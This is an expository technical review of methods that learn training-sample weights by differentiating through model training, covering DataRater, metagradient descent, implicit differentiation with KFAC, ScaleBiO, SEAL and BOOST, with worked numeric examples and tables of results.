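Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) named the problem in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. They studied how to choose the learner's step size rather than sample weights. In their model problem, gradient noise raises the loss most in steep directions. A smaller step size reduces this effect and lowers the loss immediately, but it slows progress in flatter directions, where most of the remaining improvement lies. The one-step choice was optimal if there was no noise, or if the curvature and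 noise were the same in every direction. Neither condition holds for most neural networks. In their experiments with real networks, even a horizon of 100 updates gave step sizes that were too small by multiple orders of magnitude.

The same bias affects sample weights when their sum isn't fixed, which is partly why Ren and colleagues divide each weight by the sum. But fixing the sum doesn't remove the bias between samples. A sample that reduces the loss in steep directions can still take weight from one whose benefit takes longer to appear.

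The benefit of a longer horizon varies between experiments. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) tuned the settings of the learner's optimiser. Differentiating through all 200 updates of a short training run clearly beat short horizons on small tabular datasets, but differentiating through 1,000 updates gave little advantage on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. One suggested explanation is that on harder problems the tuning gets stuck in similarly good solutions whatever the horizon.

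In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a text generator by rewarding each text according to its meta-gradient, aiming to give any model trained on the texts a chosen property. In one test, the changes to some of the weights of GPT-2, a small language model, had to form a picture of the number 67. They compared horizons of 1, 8 and 96 updates. The results were only weakly related to the horizon, although longer horizons made them more stable and only the generator trained with 96 updates produced a perfect picture. The choice of optimiser had a clearer effect. Differentiating through Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives, worked, but differentiating through plain gradient descent failed even with a tuned step size.

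### How to store a training run

A program can evaluate the formula for $k$ updates without writing out a Hessian. It starts with the vector $\gamma(\theta_k)$ and multiplies it by one factor at a time, from the last update back to the first. Each multiplication takes only a few times as much computation as an ordinary gradient. The difficulty is memory, because each factor depends on the learner's parameters at that update, which training has overwritten.

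According to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), standard software needs terabytes to record every operation of a training run, even for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Saving only the learner's state between updates takes less, but still too much for a large model. With Adam, the state consists of the parameters and two running averages for each of them. For a billion parameters at four bytes per number, that comes to 12 gigabytes per update, or 12 terabytes for 1,000 updates.

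Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and recomputes the others by rerunning parts of the training. It divides the run into $b$ segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then returns to the last segment, divides that in the same way, and continues until it has $b$ consecutive states in memory. After working backward through these, it deletes them and recomputes the states before them. For a run of $T$ updates, storage grows in proportion to $b\log_b T$, and the training has to be done $1+\log_b T$ times. With $T=1{,}000$ and $b=10$, this means about 30 saved states, or 360 gigabytes in the example, and four times the computation of ordinary training, plus the backward passes. The result is exact if each repetition uses the same data order and random numbers.

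An exact derivative can still be useless. If the curvature in some direction is 21 and the step size is 0.1, each training step multiplies a small change in that direction by $-1.1$, and 100 steps multiply it by almost 14,000. Engstrom and colleagues found that the meta-gradients of standard training were often infinite and generally no help in optimisation. They therefore looked for forms of training in which the final model responds smoothly to small changes in the data. To measure this, they trained a network three times, changing the images slightly more each time, and checked whether its parameters kept moving in the same direction. For a small image classifier, widening the layers, scaling down the final output and normalising each layer before its nonlinear function instead of after it all helped, but accuracy fell slightly. A developer who wants to differentiate through a long run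 may therefore have to change how the model trains.

### DataRater: a short horizon with large models

DataRater, which Calian and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, differentiates through only two updates but uses much larger models than earlier work. Its outer loss is the prediction loss on held-out text from the training corpus.

The weight network has 50 million parameters and trains together with eight language models of 400 million parameters each. In every round, each language model takes two updates on batches of 128 weighted passages. The program then computes each model's loss on 128 held-out passages, differentiates back through both updates, and averages the resulting changes to the weight network. It occasionally restarts the language models so that the scores reflect both early and late training. The published results use a weight network trained for 8,000 rounds on 64 of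 Google's TPU chips.

Calian and colleagues also tried horizons of one, four and eight updates, and found that two did about as well as more. Much longer horizons might still help, since a full training run of a 400-million-parameter model took 30,000 updates. The softmax also fixes the total weight in each batch, which rules out the bias toward small step sizes. The size of the language models mattered more than the horizon, and scores learned with 400-million-parameter models were better than those learned with 150-million-parameter models.

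They then used the scores to discard text and trained new models on the rest. To decide how much to discard from each corpus, they tried five proportions on models with 50 million parameters, and the best proportion was the same for larger models. The table compares models with a billion parameters, trained with and without the filter. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a description.

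| Corpus | Share discarded | Loss on held-out text | Loss on Wikipedia | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (least filtered) | 75% | 2.08 → 2.03 | 2.35 → 2.24 | 41.5% → 46.2% |
| C4 without cleaning | 50% | 1.64 → 1.59 | 3.01 → 2.99 | 35.0% → 36.9% |
| C4 (most filtered) | 10% | 2.64 → 2.63 | 2.95 → 2.97 | 50.3% → 50.8% |

The filter improved 73 of 84 results across four model sizes, three corpora and seven measures. There was little left to filter out of C4, which people had already cleaned with hand-written rules.

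At best, filtering with DataRater matched a billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text while using 46.6 percent less computation. This figure includes the computation for scoring the text but not for training the weight network, which took 58.4 percent as much as training one such model on unfiltered text. Even with the largest saving, the first model would therefore take about 112 percent of the usual computation. Two models would take 165 percent instead of 200, a saving of 17 percent. DataRater reduces total computation only if developers reuse the scores for several models or for a much larger one, and the tests did not include models above a billion parameters.

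The filter also saves computation by using more text. Discarding 75 percent means collecting four passages for every one the model learns from. This would suit generated text, but Calian and colleagues left that application to future work.

The low scores mostly went to text that people would also reject, such as garbled characters, scanning errors and long tables of numbers. Non-English text also scored low. The Pile is more than 97 percent English, so this text does little to lower the held-out loss, even when it is good. Calian and colleagues warn that a held-out set that underrepresents some groups could lead the network to devalue text about them.

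### Metagradient descent through whole runs

Metagradient descent, a method by Engstrom and colleagues, differentiates through much longer stretches of training. For data selection, it gives each sample a whole number of copies in the training set instead of a continuous weight. The program trains a model on the current copies. At one chosen update, it also includes every candidate sample with a weight of zero, which leaves the training unchanged but lets the program compute the derivative of the final loss on the target data with respect to each weight. A negative derivative means that more of that sample would lower the loss. The program then picks a random subset of the samples, adds a copy of each one with a negative derivative, and removes a copy of each one with a positive derivative. It trains again from the beginning and repeats the process.

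They first tested this on DataComp, a competition in which entrants all use the same training program and choose only the image and text pairs. At the smallest scale, their selection beat the previous best by about as much as the previous best had beaten random selection. They also chose fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters. Training on their selection instead of all the data raised accuracy from 35.2 to 36.7 percent on a set of reasoning tasks and from 41.2 to 42.5 percent on a general knowledge test. LESS, an existing selection method based on gradient alignment, reached 35.2 and 41.8 percent.

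The fine-tuning tests showed signs of overfitting. The method adjusted 270,679 separate counts to suit only a few target samples, with no weight network to tie similar samples together.

### Longer segments and a small weighting rule

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, October 2026) reduces the computing resources that metagradient descent needs and returns to continuous weights. Driss works at the company Hiddenweights and Frick at Arena, a company that collects people's judgments of language models' answers and supplied the main training data. Their co-authors are at these companies, UCLA, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and include Ilyas, who also worked on the original method.

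Driss and colleagues divide a training run into segments, usually 10 or 20. The learner trains through one segment with the current sample weights. The program measures the real loss, differentiates back to the start of the segment, updates the weights and moves to the next segment. After the last segment, it restarts the learner but keeps the weights. One pass through their largest dataset takes about 1,200 updates, so a segment that is a tenth of a run has about 120 updates, compared with two for DataRater.

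The learner in the experiments is a reward model, which scores a language model's answers. Each training sample contains a question, two answers and a label for the better one, and the loss is low if the reward model scores that answer higher. A reward model that gives both answers the same score has a loss of 0.693. The training data came from 155,577 judgments by Arena's users. The held-out real set and the test set each contained 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and programming (STEM), labelled by qualified people or by checking the answers.

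Learned weights brought the test loss to 0.578, 15 percent below the loss without weights. The best competitor was TRAK, an attribution method that estimates each sample's effect on the trained model and keeps the highest-scoring samples. It reached 0.619 and did best when it discarded only a tenth of the data. With three other sets of training data, learned weights beat the best competitor by 0.025 to 0.033. Most results for the competing methods come from a single run, but learned weights had the lowest loss on all four datasets.

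Driss and colleagues report that performance suffers significantly when segments are so short that their number approaches the number of updates, and suggest that this may explain some of the earlier disappointments with learned weights. They also directly compared a horizon of one update with a horizon of the full run, 234 updates, on 30,000 human judgments. The long horizon did better once training had gone through at least four rounds. However, both versions changed each weight by a fixed amount that depended only on the sign of its derivative. This put the one-step version at a disadvantage, because a one-step derivative is often close to zero and noisy, and the rule of Ren and colleagues would have changed such a weight only slightly. The result is good evidence against one-step horizons in this form of training, but not against every one-step method.

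The longer horizon also requires more compute. With 77,000 human judgments, the weights offered a better trade-off than the competing methods only after 58 GPU-hours, even though the learner had just half a billion parameters.

All these results used a separate weight for each comparison. To weight new data and larger models, Driss and colleagues also tried a simple rule with a softplus output,

$$w_i=\ln\!\big(1+e^{\,a\cdot f_i+c}\big),$$

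where $f_i$ is a list of 4,608 numbers that describes the question and the two answers. It comes from an OpenAI text model that stays fixed throughout, so the rule has only 4,609 parameters to learn, the coefficients $a$ and the constant $c$. The rule adds up separate contributions from the question and each answer, so it has no direct way to check whether an answer fits its question. On a set of 45,000 human judgments and up to 2,000 STEM comparisons, it still did about as well as separate weights.

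The learned weights also carried over to larger models. Driss and colleagues learned them on a model with half a billion parameters and applied them unchanged to reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Both the separate weights and the rule gave a lower test loss than equal weights at every size. The rule also helped when they applied it to the full set of human judgments, most of which had not been used to learn it. Developers could therefore run the long-horizon computation once, on a small model. In these tests, though, the training data included 5,000 STEM comparisons, and part of the gain may come from simply identifying them.

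A long horizon also allows an outer loss that would be a poor training loss. Driss and colleagues wanted the reward model to rank language models in the same order as human judges. With equal weights, the rank correlation was 0.541, where 1 means the same order. Training directly on a smooth version of the correlation lowered it to 0.325. Keeping the ordinary training loss and using the correlation only to learn the weights raised it to 0.625.

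### Weighting compared with training on the real data

Driss and colleagues used 33,000 human judgments as the main training data and compared three uses of the STEM comparisons: training on all of them, using all of them to learn the weights, or using 250 to learn the weights and training on the rest. The third option had the lowest test loss at every amount of STEM data they tried, from a quarter of the set to all of it.

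This result supports learned weights more strongly than a test against equal weights would, because every option had the same real data. It doesn't support replacing direct training with weighting, since the best option used nearly all the STEM comparisons for direct training. The weights may have helped partly by making those comparisons count for more than the general judgments. Giving all STEM comparisons one fixed, higher weight would show how much of the gain requires individual weights.

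Driss and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why training on real data last may not be enough. They consider linear regression in which about half the generated labels are right and the rest are off by a fixed amount $\delta$, in a pattern that depends on an irrelevant feature. A learner that first fits all the generated data learns to use this feature. If the number of real samples is fixed and smaller than the number of parameters, fine-tuning on them can't fully correct this, and an error of order $\delta^2$ remains however much generated data there is. Choosing the subset of generated data that gives the lowest real loss instead brings the error to zero as the amount of generated data grows.

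In Li and Zou's regression, training on real data last did remove the lasting error, because the real data could grow until it determined the rule by itself. Weights should therefore help most when there is too little real data to teach the task but enough to tell good generated samples from bad ones. The proof assumes that the program finds the best subset, which gradient descent may not do.

### Mixing human and machine-made labels

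The most direct test on generated data used labels from Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model. Driss and colleagues had it label the same questions and answers that Arena's users had judged, and its labels matched the users' 68 percent of the time. They then combined 45,000 comparisons labeled by humans with 110,000 others labeled by Gemini, because machine-made labels are much cheaper to collect. This time they aimed for a low loss on Expert, a set of demanding questions from Arena's own data, using 3,000 comparisons to learn the weights and 547 for the test.

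Without weights, the human labels alone gave the best result. Gemini's labels alone did poorly, and adding them to the human labels gave a result between the two, even though it more than tripled the amount of data. With weights learned without anyone specifying which of Gemini's labels to trust, Gemini's labels alone came much closer to matching the human ones, and the mixture did better than either source.

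The weights also lowered the influence of unreliable human data. In another test, Driss and colleagues added 10,000 judgments that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users. The weights of these judgments fell during training, and the reward model recovered its lost performance in almost all the mixtures.

The weights overfit on Expert. With the full set of human judgments, the first few changes to the weights lowered the test loss, but further changes raised it again while the loss kept improving on the 3,000 human-labelled Expert comparisons used to learn the weights. Driss and colleagues limited the overfitting by using 100 other comparisons to choose when to stop. The unweighted learners never used the 3,000 comparisons, so a fairer baseline would add them to the 45,000 human labels. With only 547 test comparisons, a small advantage over that baseline would be hard to detect.

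## Avoiding the differentiated update by comparing two models

Differentiating through training takes a lot of computation because the program has to go back through the learner's updates one at a time. The bilevel problem, however, depends only on the parameters at the end of training. Once the learner has almost finished training on the weighted data, a program can calculate how changing one sample's weight would shift the final parameters, without going back through the updates. It can do this from the curvature of the training loss, or by training a second copy of the learner and comparing the two copies' losses.

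### Implicit differentiation

At the solution $\theta^*$ of the inner problem, the weighted training gradient is zero: $\sum_k w_k\,g_k(\theta^*)=0$. Now raise $w_i$ a little. The sum changes by $g_i$ directly, and it also changes because $\theta^*$ moves. The second change is the movement multiplied by $H$, the Hessian of the weighted training loss. The sum has to stay at zero, so

$$g_i+H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dw_i}=0,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{dL_{\text{real}}(\theta^*)}{dw_i}=-\gamma(\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}g_i(\theta^*).$$

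*Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2019) proves the general form of this result, for any setting that affects the training loss.

The formula divides the gradient alignment in each direction by that direction's curvature, then adds the results. The earlier sample had an alignment of $-0.5$ in a direction of curvature 1 and $+0.1$ in a direction of curvature 0.01. The one-step rule adds the two alignments to get $-0.4$ and lowers the sample's weight, but dividing by curvature first gives $-0.5+10=9.5$, which raises it. Implicit differentiation therefore has the effect of an infinite horizon without storing past updates.

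This only works if the inner problem is nearly solved, because the derivation assumes a training gradient of zero. Large networks rarely reach that point. According to *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026), programs usually evaluate the formula at the learner's current parameters instead, so the result is an approximation of unknown quality. The Hessian must also be invertible, which it isn't if the loss is completely flat in some direction. And if the learner fits every sample perfectly, each $g_i(\theta^*)$ is zero and the weights have no influence on the solution. A small penalty on large parameters helps with both of these last problems, because it adds curvature in every direction and prevents a perfect fit.

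### Approximating the inverse Hessian

For a learner with only a million parameters, the Hessian has $10^{12}$ entries, or 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Programs therefore build up the inverse from products of the Hessian with a vector. One such method is the Neumann series,

$$H^{-1}=a\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(I-aH)^k,$$

where the scale $a$ has to be small enough for the steepest direction. In the example, $a=1$ is suitable. The first term alone gives the one-step answer, $-0.4$. Five terms give $-0.01$, six give $+0.09$, and getting close to 9.5 takes hundreds. *Nystrom Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation* (2023) adds that the series can be numerically unstable, as can conjugate gradient, the usual alternative.

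Liao and colleagues use KFAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), an existing approximation that doesn't require a long series. It treats each layer of the network separately and approximates the layer's curvature with two small matrices, $A$, computed from the layer's inputs, and $B$, computed from the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its exact curvature matrix would have $10^{12}$ entries, but $A$ and $B$ together have 2 million. Adding a small constant to their diagonals makes both matrices invertible.

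The effect on sample weights is easy to see from the earlier formula for a fully connected layer, in which $z$ is a sample's input to the layer and $\delta$ its error signal. The layer's contribution to the alignment of samples $i$ and $j$ changes from $(z_i\cdot z_j)(\delta_i\cdot\delta_j)$ to

$$(z_i^{\top}A^{-1}z_j)\,(\delta_i^{\top}B^{-1}\delta_j).$$

Features that are strong in nearly every sample now count for less, and two samples that share an unusual feature count as more alike.

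Liao and colleagues tested KFAC on Meta-Weight-Net, the small network that turns a sample's loss into its weight. They used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the largest class had between 10 and 200 times as many images as the smallest, with ten held-out images per class. KFAC beat the original one-step method by 0.2 to 2.2 points of accuracy in nine of ten settings, and did 0.4 points worse in the other, CIFAR-100 with the strongest imbalance. The average gain was about 0.7 points, and several of the differences could be noise. Liao and colleagues suggest that curvature stabilises training when the imbalance is extreme, but on both datasets the largest gain came at the mildest imbalance.

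The extra computation is manageable. In a test with wrong labels and a ResNet-18 classifier, recomputing $A$ and $B$ only every tenth iteration cut the time per iteration from 0.69 to 0.26 seconds but raised the best test loss from 1.24 to 1.35. The largest learner tested was BERT, a language model with a little over 100 million parameters. KFAC gave the best accuracy with BERT too, and used only slightly more memory than a method that ignores curvature. It is not yet known whether this would hold for models with billions of parameters.

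### A second model in place of the inverse

The penalty method needs no Hessian at all. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ScaleBiO*, brought it to large language models. It trains two copies of the learner. One copy, with parameters $\psi$, trains on the weighted data alone. The other, $\theta$, trains on the weighted data and the held-out real set together. The full problem is

$$\min_{w,\theta}\;\max_{\psi}\;\;L_{\text{real}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\big[L_{\text{train}}(\theta,w)-L_{\text{train}}(\psi,w)\big].$$

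The bracket measures how much worse $\theta$ fits the weighted data than a model trained only on that data, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for this gap. When $\alpha$ is large, $\theta$ must nearly solve the original training problem. The real loss can then be low only if the weights ensure that a model fit to the weighted data also does well on real data.

The weight $w_i$ occurs in only two places, as the factor in front of $\ell_i(\theta)$ and of $\ell_i(\psi)$. Changing it also moves the best $\theta$ and the best $\psi$, but at an optimum a small movement leaves the objective unchanged to first order. The derivative is therefore

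$$\alpha\,\big[\ell_i(\theta)-\ell_i(\psi)\big].$$

The change in a sample's weight depends only on the gap between the two models' losses on that sample. If $\theta$ has the lower loss, training on real data has made the model better at this sample, and the weight rises. If $\theta$ has the higher loss, fitting the sample conflicts with fitting the real data, and the weight falls. The program computes both losses with forward passes.

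Comparing two models is closely related to implicit differentiation. For large $\alpha$, the real data shifts $\theta$ away from $\psi$ by about $-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}H^{-1}\gamma$. The loss on sample $i$ then changes by about $-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\gamma^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$. Multiplying this change by $\alpha$ gives the implicit derivative, with ordinary training of a second model replacing the Hessian inversion.

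In the example with two samples at 1.2 and $-1$, each sample has weight 0.5 and the real value is 1. Training on the weighted samples alone gives $\psi=0.1$, their average. Training on the real value as well, with $\alpha=9$, gives $\theta=(1+9\times0.1)/10=0.19$.

| Sample | Loss at $\psi$ | Loss at $\theta$ | Gap times 9 | Implicit derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.605 | 0.510 | −0.85 | −0.99 |
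| −1 | 0.605 | 0.708 | +0.93 | +0.99 |

A descent step of size 0.1 changes the weights to about 0.585 and 0.407, and retraining with these weights moves $\psi$ from 0.1 to 0.30. A larger penalty $\alpha$ is more accurate in theory but more sensitive to noise in practice. With $\alpha=99$, the estimates improve to $-0.98$ and $+0.98$, but the two models' losses on each sample differ by only about 0.01, and the program multiplies any error in training either model by 99.

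### ScaleBiO

In each iteration, ScaleBiO takes one step on $\psi$, one on $\theta$ and one on the weights, without waiting for either model to converge. To save memory, it updates only one randomly chosen block of each model's parameters at a time. Pan and colleagues prove that the error in the meta-gradient is of order $1/\alpha$ if the training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction. The training losses of neural networks don't satisfy this condition. The guaranteed convergence is also slow, since halving the remaining gradient can take 128 times as many steps.

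ScaleBiO learns one weight per source of data. In two tests with GPT-2, the correct weights were known. The first test mixed 1,000 clean training samples with 9,000 whose answers had been replaced with a full stop, and the weight of the corrupted source fell to almost zero. The second used training data that was half English and half Chinese, with held-out data that was 60 percent Chinese, and the learned weights came close to the same 6:4 ratio. A third test mixed 9,000 answers from an older language model with 1,000 from GPT-4, and ScaleBiO gave more weight to the GPT-4 answers. Because the held-out answers also came from GPT-4, this test shows that the weights can match a target, but it is weaker evidence that they can reflect quality.

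Pan and colleagues then used the method to choose 20,000 samples from ten sources for fine-tuning models with up to 32 billion parameters. On Qwen-2.5-32B, accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K was 87.1 percent with learned weights and 78.1 percent with equal ones. On the harder MATH test, the figures were 59.8 and 54.0 percent. The two rival selection methods they tried ran out of memory at this size. The best weights differed considerably between model families, so weights learned with one family may not suit another.

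### What SEAL leaves out

In *SEAL*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave every sample its own weight. They wanted to fine-tune chat models without making them less safe, so their held-out set consisted of examples of safe behavior. Their full algorithm trains both $\theta$ and $\psi$, but their experiments by default use a version without $\psi$, which needs less compute. They argue that a very large model could fit all the training samples almost perfectly, which would make $\ell_i(\psi)$ close to zero. The loss gap then reduces to $\ell_i(\theta)$, the sample's loss under the model that has trained on real data.

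This brings back the difficulty of telling a bad sample from a hard one. If we add a sample at 3 to the example above, with a weight so small that it hardly affects either model, its loss is 4.21 at $\psi$ and 3.95 at $\theta$. Its loss gap is the most negative of the three, so the full method would raise its weight the most. The cheaper version uses only the loss at $\theta$, which is the highest of the three, so it would lower the sample's weight the most. The argument for dropping $\psi$ also has a problem, because if one set of parameters did fit every sample perfectly, it would solve the training problem whatever the weights were, and there would be no need to learn them.

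In the experiments, the penalty started at zero and rose by only 0.02 or 0.03 per pass through the data. $\theta$ therefore trained mostly on the safe examples, and the weights ranked samples roughly by how surprising they were to a model trained for safety. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the best-ranked 80 percent of a dataset that contained harmful dialogues. GPT-4 compared its answers with those of a model fine-tuned on all the data, and preferred them in 61 percent of cases on average over three test sets. When the 80 percent was selected at random, the figure was 53 percent.

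In their later paper, Du and colleagues compared SEAL and ScaleBiO, with a separate weight for each sample in both. They fine-tuned chat models on the 1,000 samples with the lowest weights and measured how often the models then complied with harmful requests, so a higher rate meant the method was better at finding harmful data. The average rate was 29.3 percent for random samples, 35.3 for SEAL and 37.4 for ScaleBiO. SEAL did worse than ScaleBiO on two of the three models but 6 points better on Llama-3.1-8B. In choosing training data for mathematics and programming, SEAL averaged 20.7, ScaleBiO 21.7 and random selection 21.5. SEAL, which doesn't use a second model, thus scored a point or two lower on average but took 39.6 hours instead of 59.8, though neither method justified its computation on the second task. Du and colleagues trace some of the weaknesses of ScaleBiO's objective to the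 way it trains a weight network, and propose TESS, which fits the network to the loss gaps directly.

### BOOST: one weight for each dialogue

The penalty method suits the synthetic dialogues of Verma and colleagues, because the same generator produces both good and bad ones. Their algorithm is called BOOST, for Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories. For each real training dialogue, they made one synthetic dialogue by keeping the first two steps and having a language model continue from there, playing both the agent and its environment. They used the model that they were about to fine-tune, so that the learner couldn't benefit from a stronger model's knowledge.

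BOOST's weight network, the weighting head, has two to four layers. Its input is a summary of the whole dialogue, taken from the language model before fine-tuning. The program computes each summary once and stores it, which saves time and keeps the inputs stable while the learner changes. A softmax over the batch turns the network's scores into weights. For one setting, Verma and colleagues list a batch size of 1, with 16 batches accumulated per update. A softmax over a single dialogue always gives 1, so the weights can only have had an effect in that setting if the softmax covered all 16 dialogues.

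Each round of training has four phases:

1. Train $\psi$ on the weighted mixture of real and synthetic dialogues for 20 or 32 steps.
2. Copy $\psi$ into $\theta$.
3. Train $\theta$ for the same number of steps on the held-out real dialogues and the weighted mixture together.
4. Take one step on the weighting head, using the loss gap between $\theta$ and $\psi$.

In every phase, the program freezes the parts it isn't training, so the sample weights never change at the same time as a model. The copy in phase 2 is the warm start. In ScaleBiO, the two models train independently and can drift apart for reasons unrelated to the real data, which adds noise to the loss gap. The weighting head also learns up to ten times more slowly than the models, so that they can settle before the weights change again.

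An ablation on WebShop, the simulated shopping site, tested all eight combinations of these three choices. The average reward was 0.43 with all three and 0.20 with none. Removing only the warm start lowered the reward to 0.27, and removing only the frozen alternation lowered it to 0.21, although that result was very uncertain. Removing only the slower weight updates lowered it by 0.03, which is within the noise. *BLADE* (2026), which uses a penalty method to select individual tokens, also synchronises its two models periodically, and reports that this stabilises training and allows a moderate penalty.

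The warm start also changes what the loss gap measures. At $\psi$ the weighted training gradient is close to zero, so the first steps of phase 3 move $\theta$ roughly along $-\gamma$. After a few steps, the loss gap is proportional to plain gradient alignment. Curvature affects the gap as $\theta$ approaches its own optimum, which may take more than 20 or 32 steps. BOOST's weights are probably between those given by the one-step rule and the implicit derivative.

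To save memory, the two models share one language model and differ only in the small value heads that estimate future reward. If the shared language model is also trained in phase 3, the held-out dialogues influence $\psi$ as well as $\theta$, so the difference between the two models reflects the effect of those dialogues less accurately than the theory assumes.

### A bound with three terms

Verma and colleagues also derive a bound on how many turns the trained model needs, on average, to complete a new task. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is at most

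$$\sum_i \tilde w_i\,T_i\;+\;C\,T_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{K+\log(2/\delta)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}\;+\;\Delta,\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i\tilde w_i^2}.$$

Here $\tilde w_i$ are the normalised weights, $T_i$ is the average number of turns the model needs on training task $i$, $T_{\max}$ is the turn limit and $C$ is a constant. $K$ measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model from its pretrained state. The task shift $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference, over all policies, between a policy's average time on the weighted training tasks and its average time on the real ones. The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of equally weighted dialogues that would carry the same information. For example, four dialogues have an effective sample size of 4 if their weights are equal, but only 1.9 if their weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

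Adding one synthetic dialogue for every real one, all with equal weights, doubles the effective sample size and shrinks the middle term by about 29 percent if $K$ stays the same. It also increases $\Delta$ if the synthetic tasks are unlike the real ones. Putting most of the weight on the few best dialogues lowers the first term but raises the middle term by reducing the effective sample size, so good weights have to balance all three terms.

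The bound holds for weights fixed in advance, whereas BOOST learns its weights from the data. BOOST also doesn't compute the effective sample size or penalise a low one. The bound describes what good weights would have to achieve, but it doesn't guarantee that BOOST finds them.

### Results with and without synthetic dialogues

Verma and colleagues tested BOOST in three environments, which were Twenty Questions, where the agent guesses an object; Car Dealer, a car negotiation; and WebShop. They used GPT-2 for the first two and Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3.5-9B for WebShop. They trained each model with two algorithms. Monte Carlo (MC) trains the critic to predict the rewards that followed, and Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL) uses the Bellman error. The low-data settings kept 2.5 to 30 percent of the training dialogues. The table gives the average reward over 64 test dialogues per setting.

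| Setting | Real, equal weights | Real and synthetic, equal weights | Real, learned weights | BOOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low data** | | | | |
| WebShop, Qwen, MC | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| WebShop, Llama, MC | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Car Dealer, MC | 26.73 | 31.08 | 36.28 | 40.92 |
| Twenty Questions, MC | 1.01 | 1.01 | 2.90 | 3.46 |
| WebShop, Qwen, ILQL | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
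| WebShop, Llama, ILQL | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Car Dealer, ILQL | 27.22 | 25.94 | 29.08 | 34.91 |
| Twenty Questions, ILQL | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| **High data** | | | | |
| WebShop, Llama, MC | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Car Dealer, MC | 32.27 | 35.09 | 41.31 | 41.42 |
| Twenty Questions, MC | 2.22 | 2.19 | 3.83 | 3.48 |
| WebShop, Llama, ILQL | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Car Dealer, ILQL | 35.33 | 33.00 | 37.55 | 37.36 |
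| Twenty Questions, ILQL | 2.60 | 2.04 | 5.38 | 5.83 |

BOOST has the highest reward in 11 of the 14 settings, including all eight with little data. Without weights, the synthetic dialogues lowered the ILQL reward in five of seven settings (Verma and colleagues write four in the text, but their table has five).

The last two columns differ only in whether the training data included synthetic dialogues, so comparing them shows how much those dialogues helped. With little data, BOOST, which used them, did better in all eight comparisons. None of the differences reaches two standard errors, but it would be surprising for all eight to favor BOOST by chance. With more data, learned weights on real dialogues alone did better in three of the six settings, so the synthetic dialogues no longer gave a consistent advantage. The standard errors cover variation between test dialogues but not between training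 runs, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Most of the improvement over equal weights appeared even without synthetic data, and some of it may not come from the weights. Verma and colleagues split the data by category, such as types of object or brands of car, and tested the models on categories missing from the training set. The held-out dialogues came from the test categories. The final policy comes from $\theta$, which trains directly on those dialogues in phase 3, but the models with equal weights never use them. Verma and colleagues call the held-out set deliberately small. By their reported fractions, however, it would contain about eight times as many real dialogues as the low-data training set for Twenty Questions, unless they also reduced the held-out set.

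### Filters, judges and source weights

The comparison with ScaleBiO's single weight per source is fairer, since both methods used the held-out dialogues. Verma and colleagues also tried two rules that don't use the held-out set. The success filter kept only the dialogues that the generator itself labelled as successful. The judge rule used Claude Opus 4.8 to identify poor synthetic dialogues, which then appeared less often in training. All the results are for Llama-3-8B on WebShop in a low-data setting.

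| Method | WebShop MC | WebShop ILQL | Car Dealer MC | Car Dealer ILQL | Twenty Questions MC | Twenty Questions ILQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.23 | 0.27 | 31.08 | 25.94 | 1.01 | 0.45 |
| Success filter | 0.25 | 0.26 | 20.08 | 22.58 | 2.18 | 0.50 |
| Judge | 0.23 | 0.27 | 19.94 | 19.00 | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| ScaleBiO | 0.35 | 0.33 | 41.58 | 29.06 | 2.80 | 0.51 |
| BOOST | 0.40 | 0.38 | 40.92 | 34.91 | 3.46 | 0.53 |

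On Car Dealer, both the filter and the judge did much worse than equal weights. A failed sale may still teach the critic which offers to avoid, but a filter that keeps only successful dialogues removes that information. The judge was a far stronger model than the GPT-2 learner, but its judgments of dialogue quality didn't match what helped this learner.

ScaleBiO achieved more than half of BOOST's gain over equal weights in five of the six settings, so much of the benefit came from the held-out data and the balance between the two sources. Weighting individual dialogues improved results further, most clearly in Car Dealer with ILQL.

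### Which dialogues gained weight

Synthetic dialogues could outrank real ones. Those that resembled real dialogues tended to gain weight, but the relation was loose. The correlation between a dialogue's change in weight and its distance from the nearest real dialogues was $-0.49$ in Car Dealer, $-0.26$ in Twenty Questions and $-0.10$ in WebShop. Similarity to real data would therefore be a poor substitute for the learned weights, at least in WebShop.

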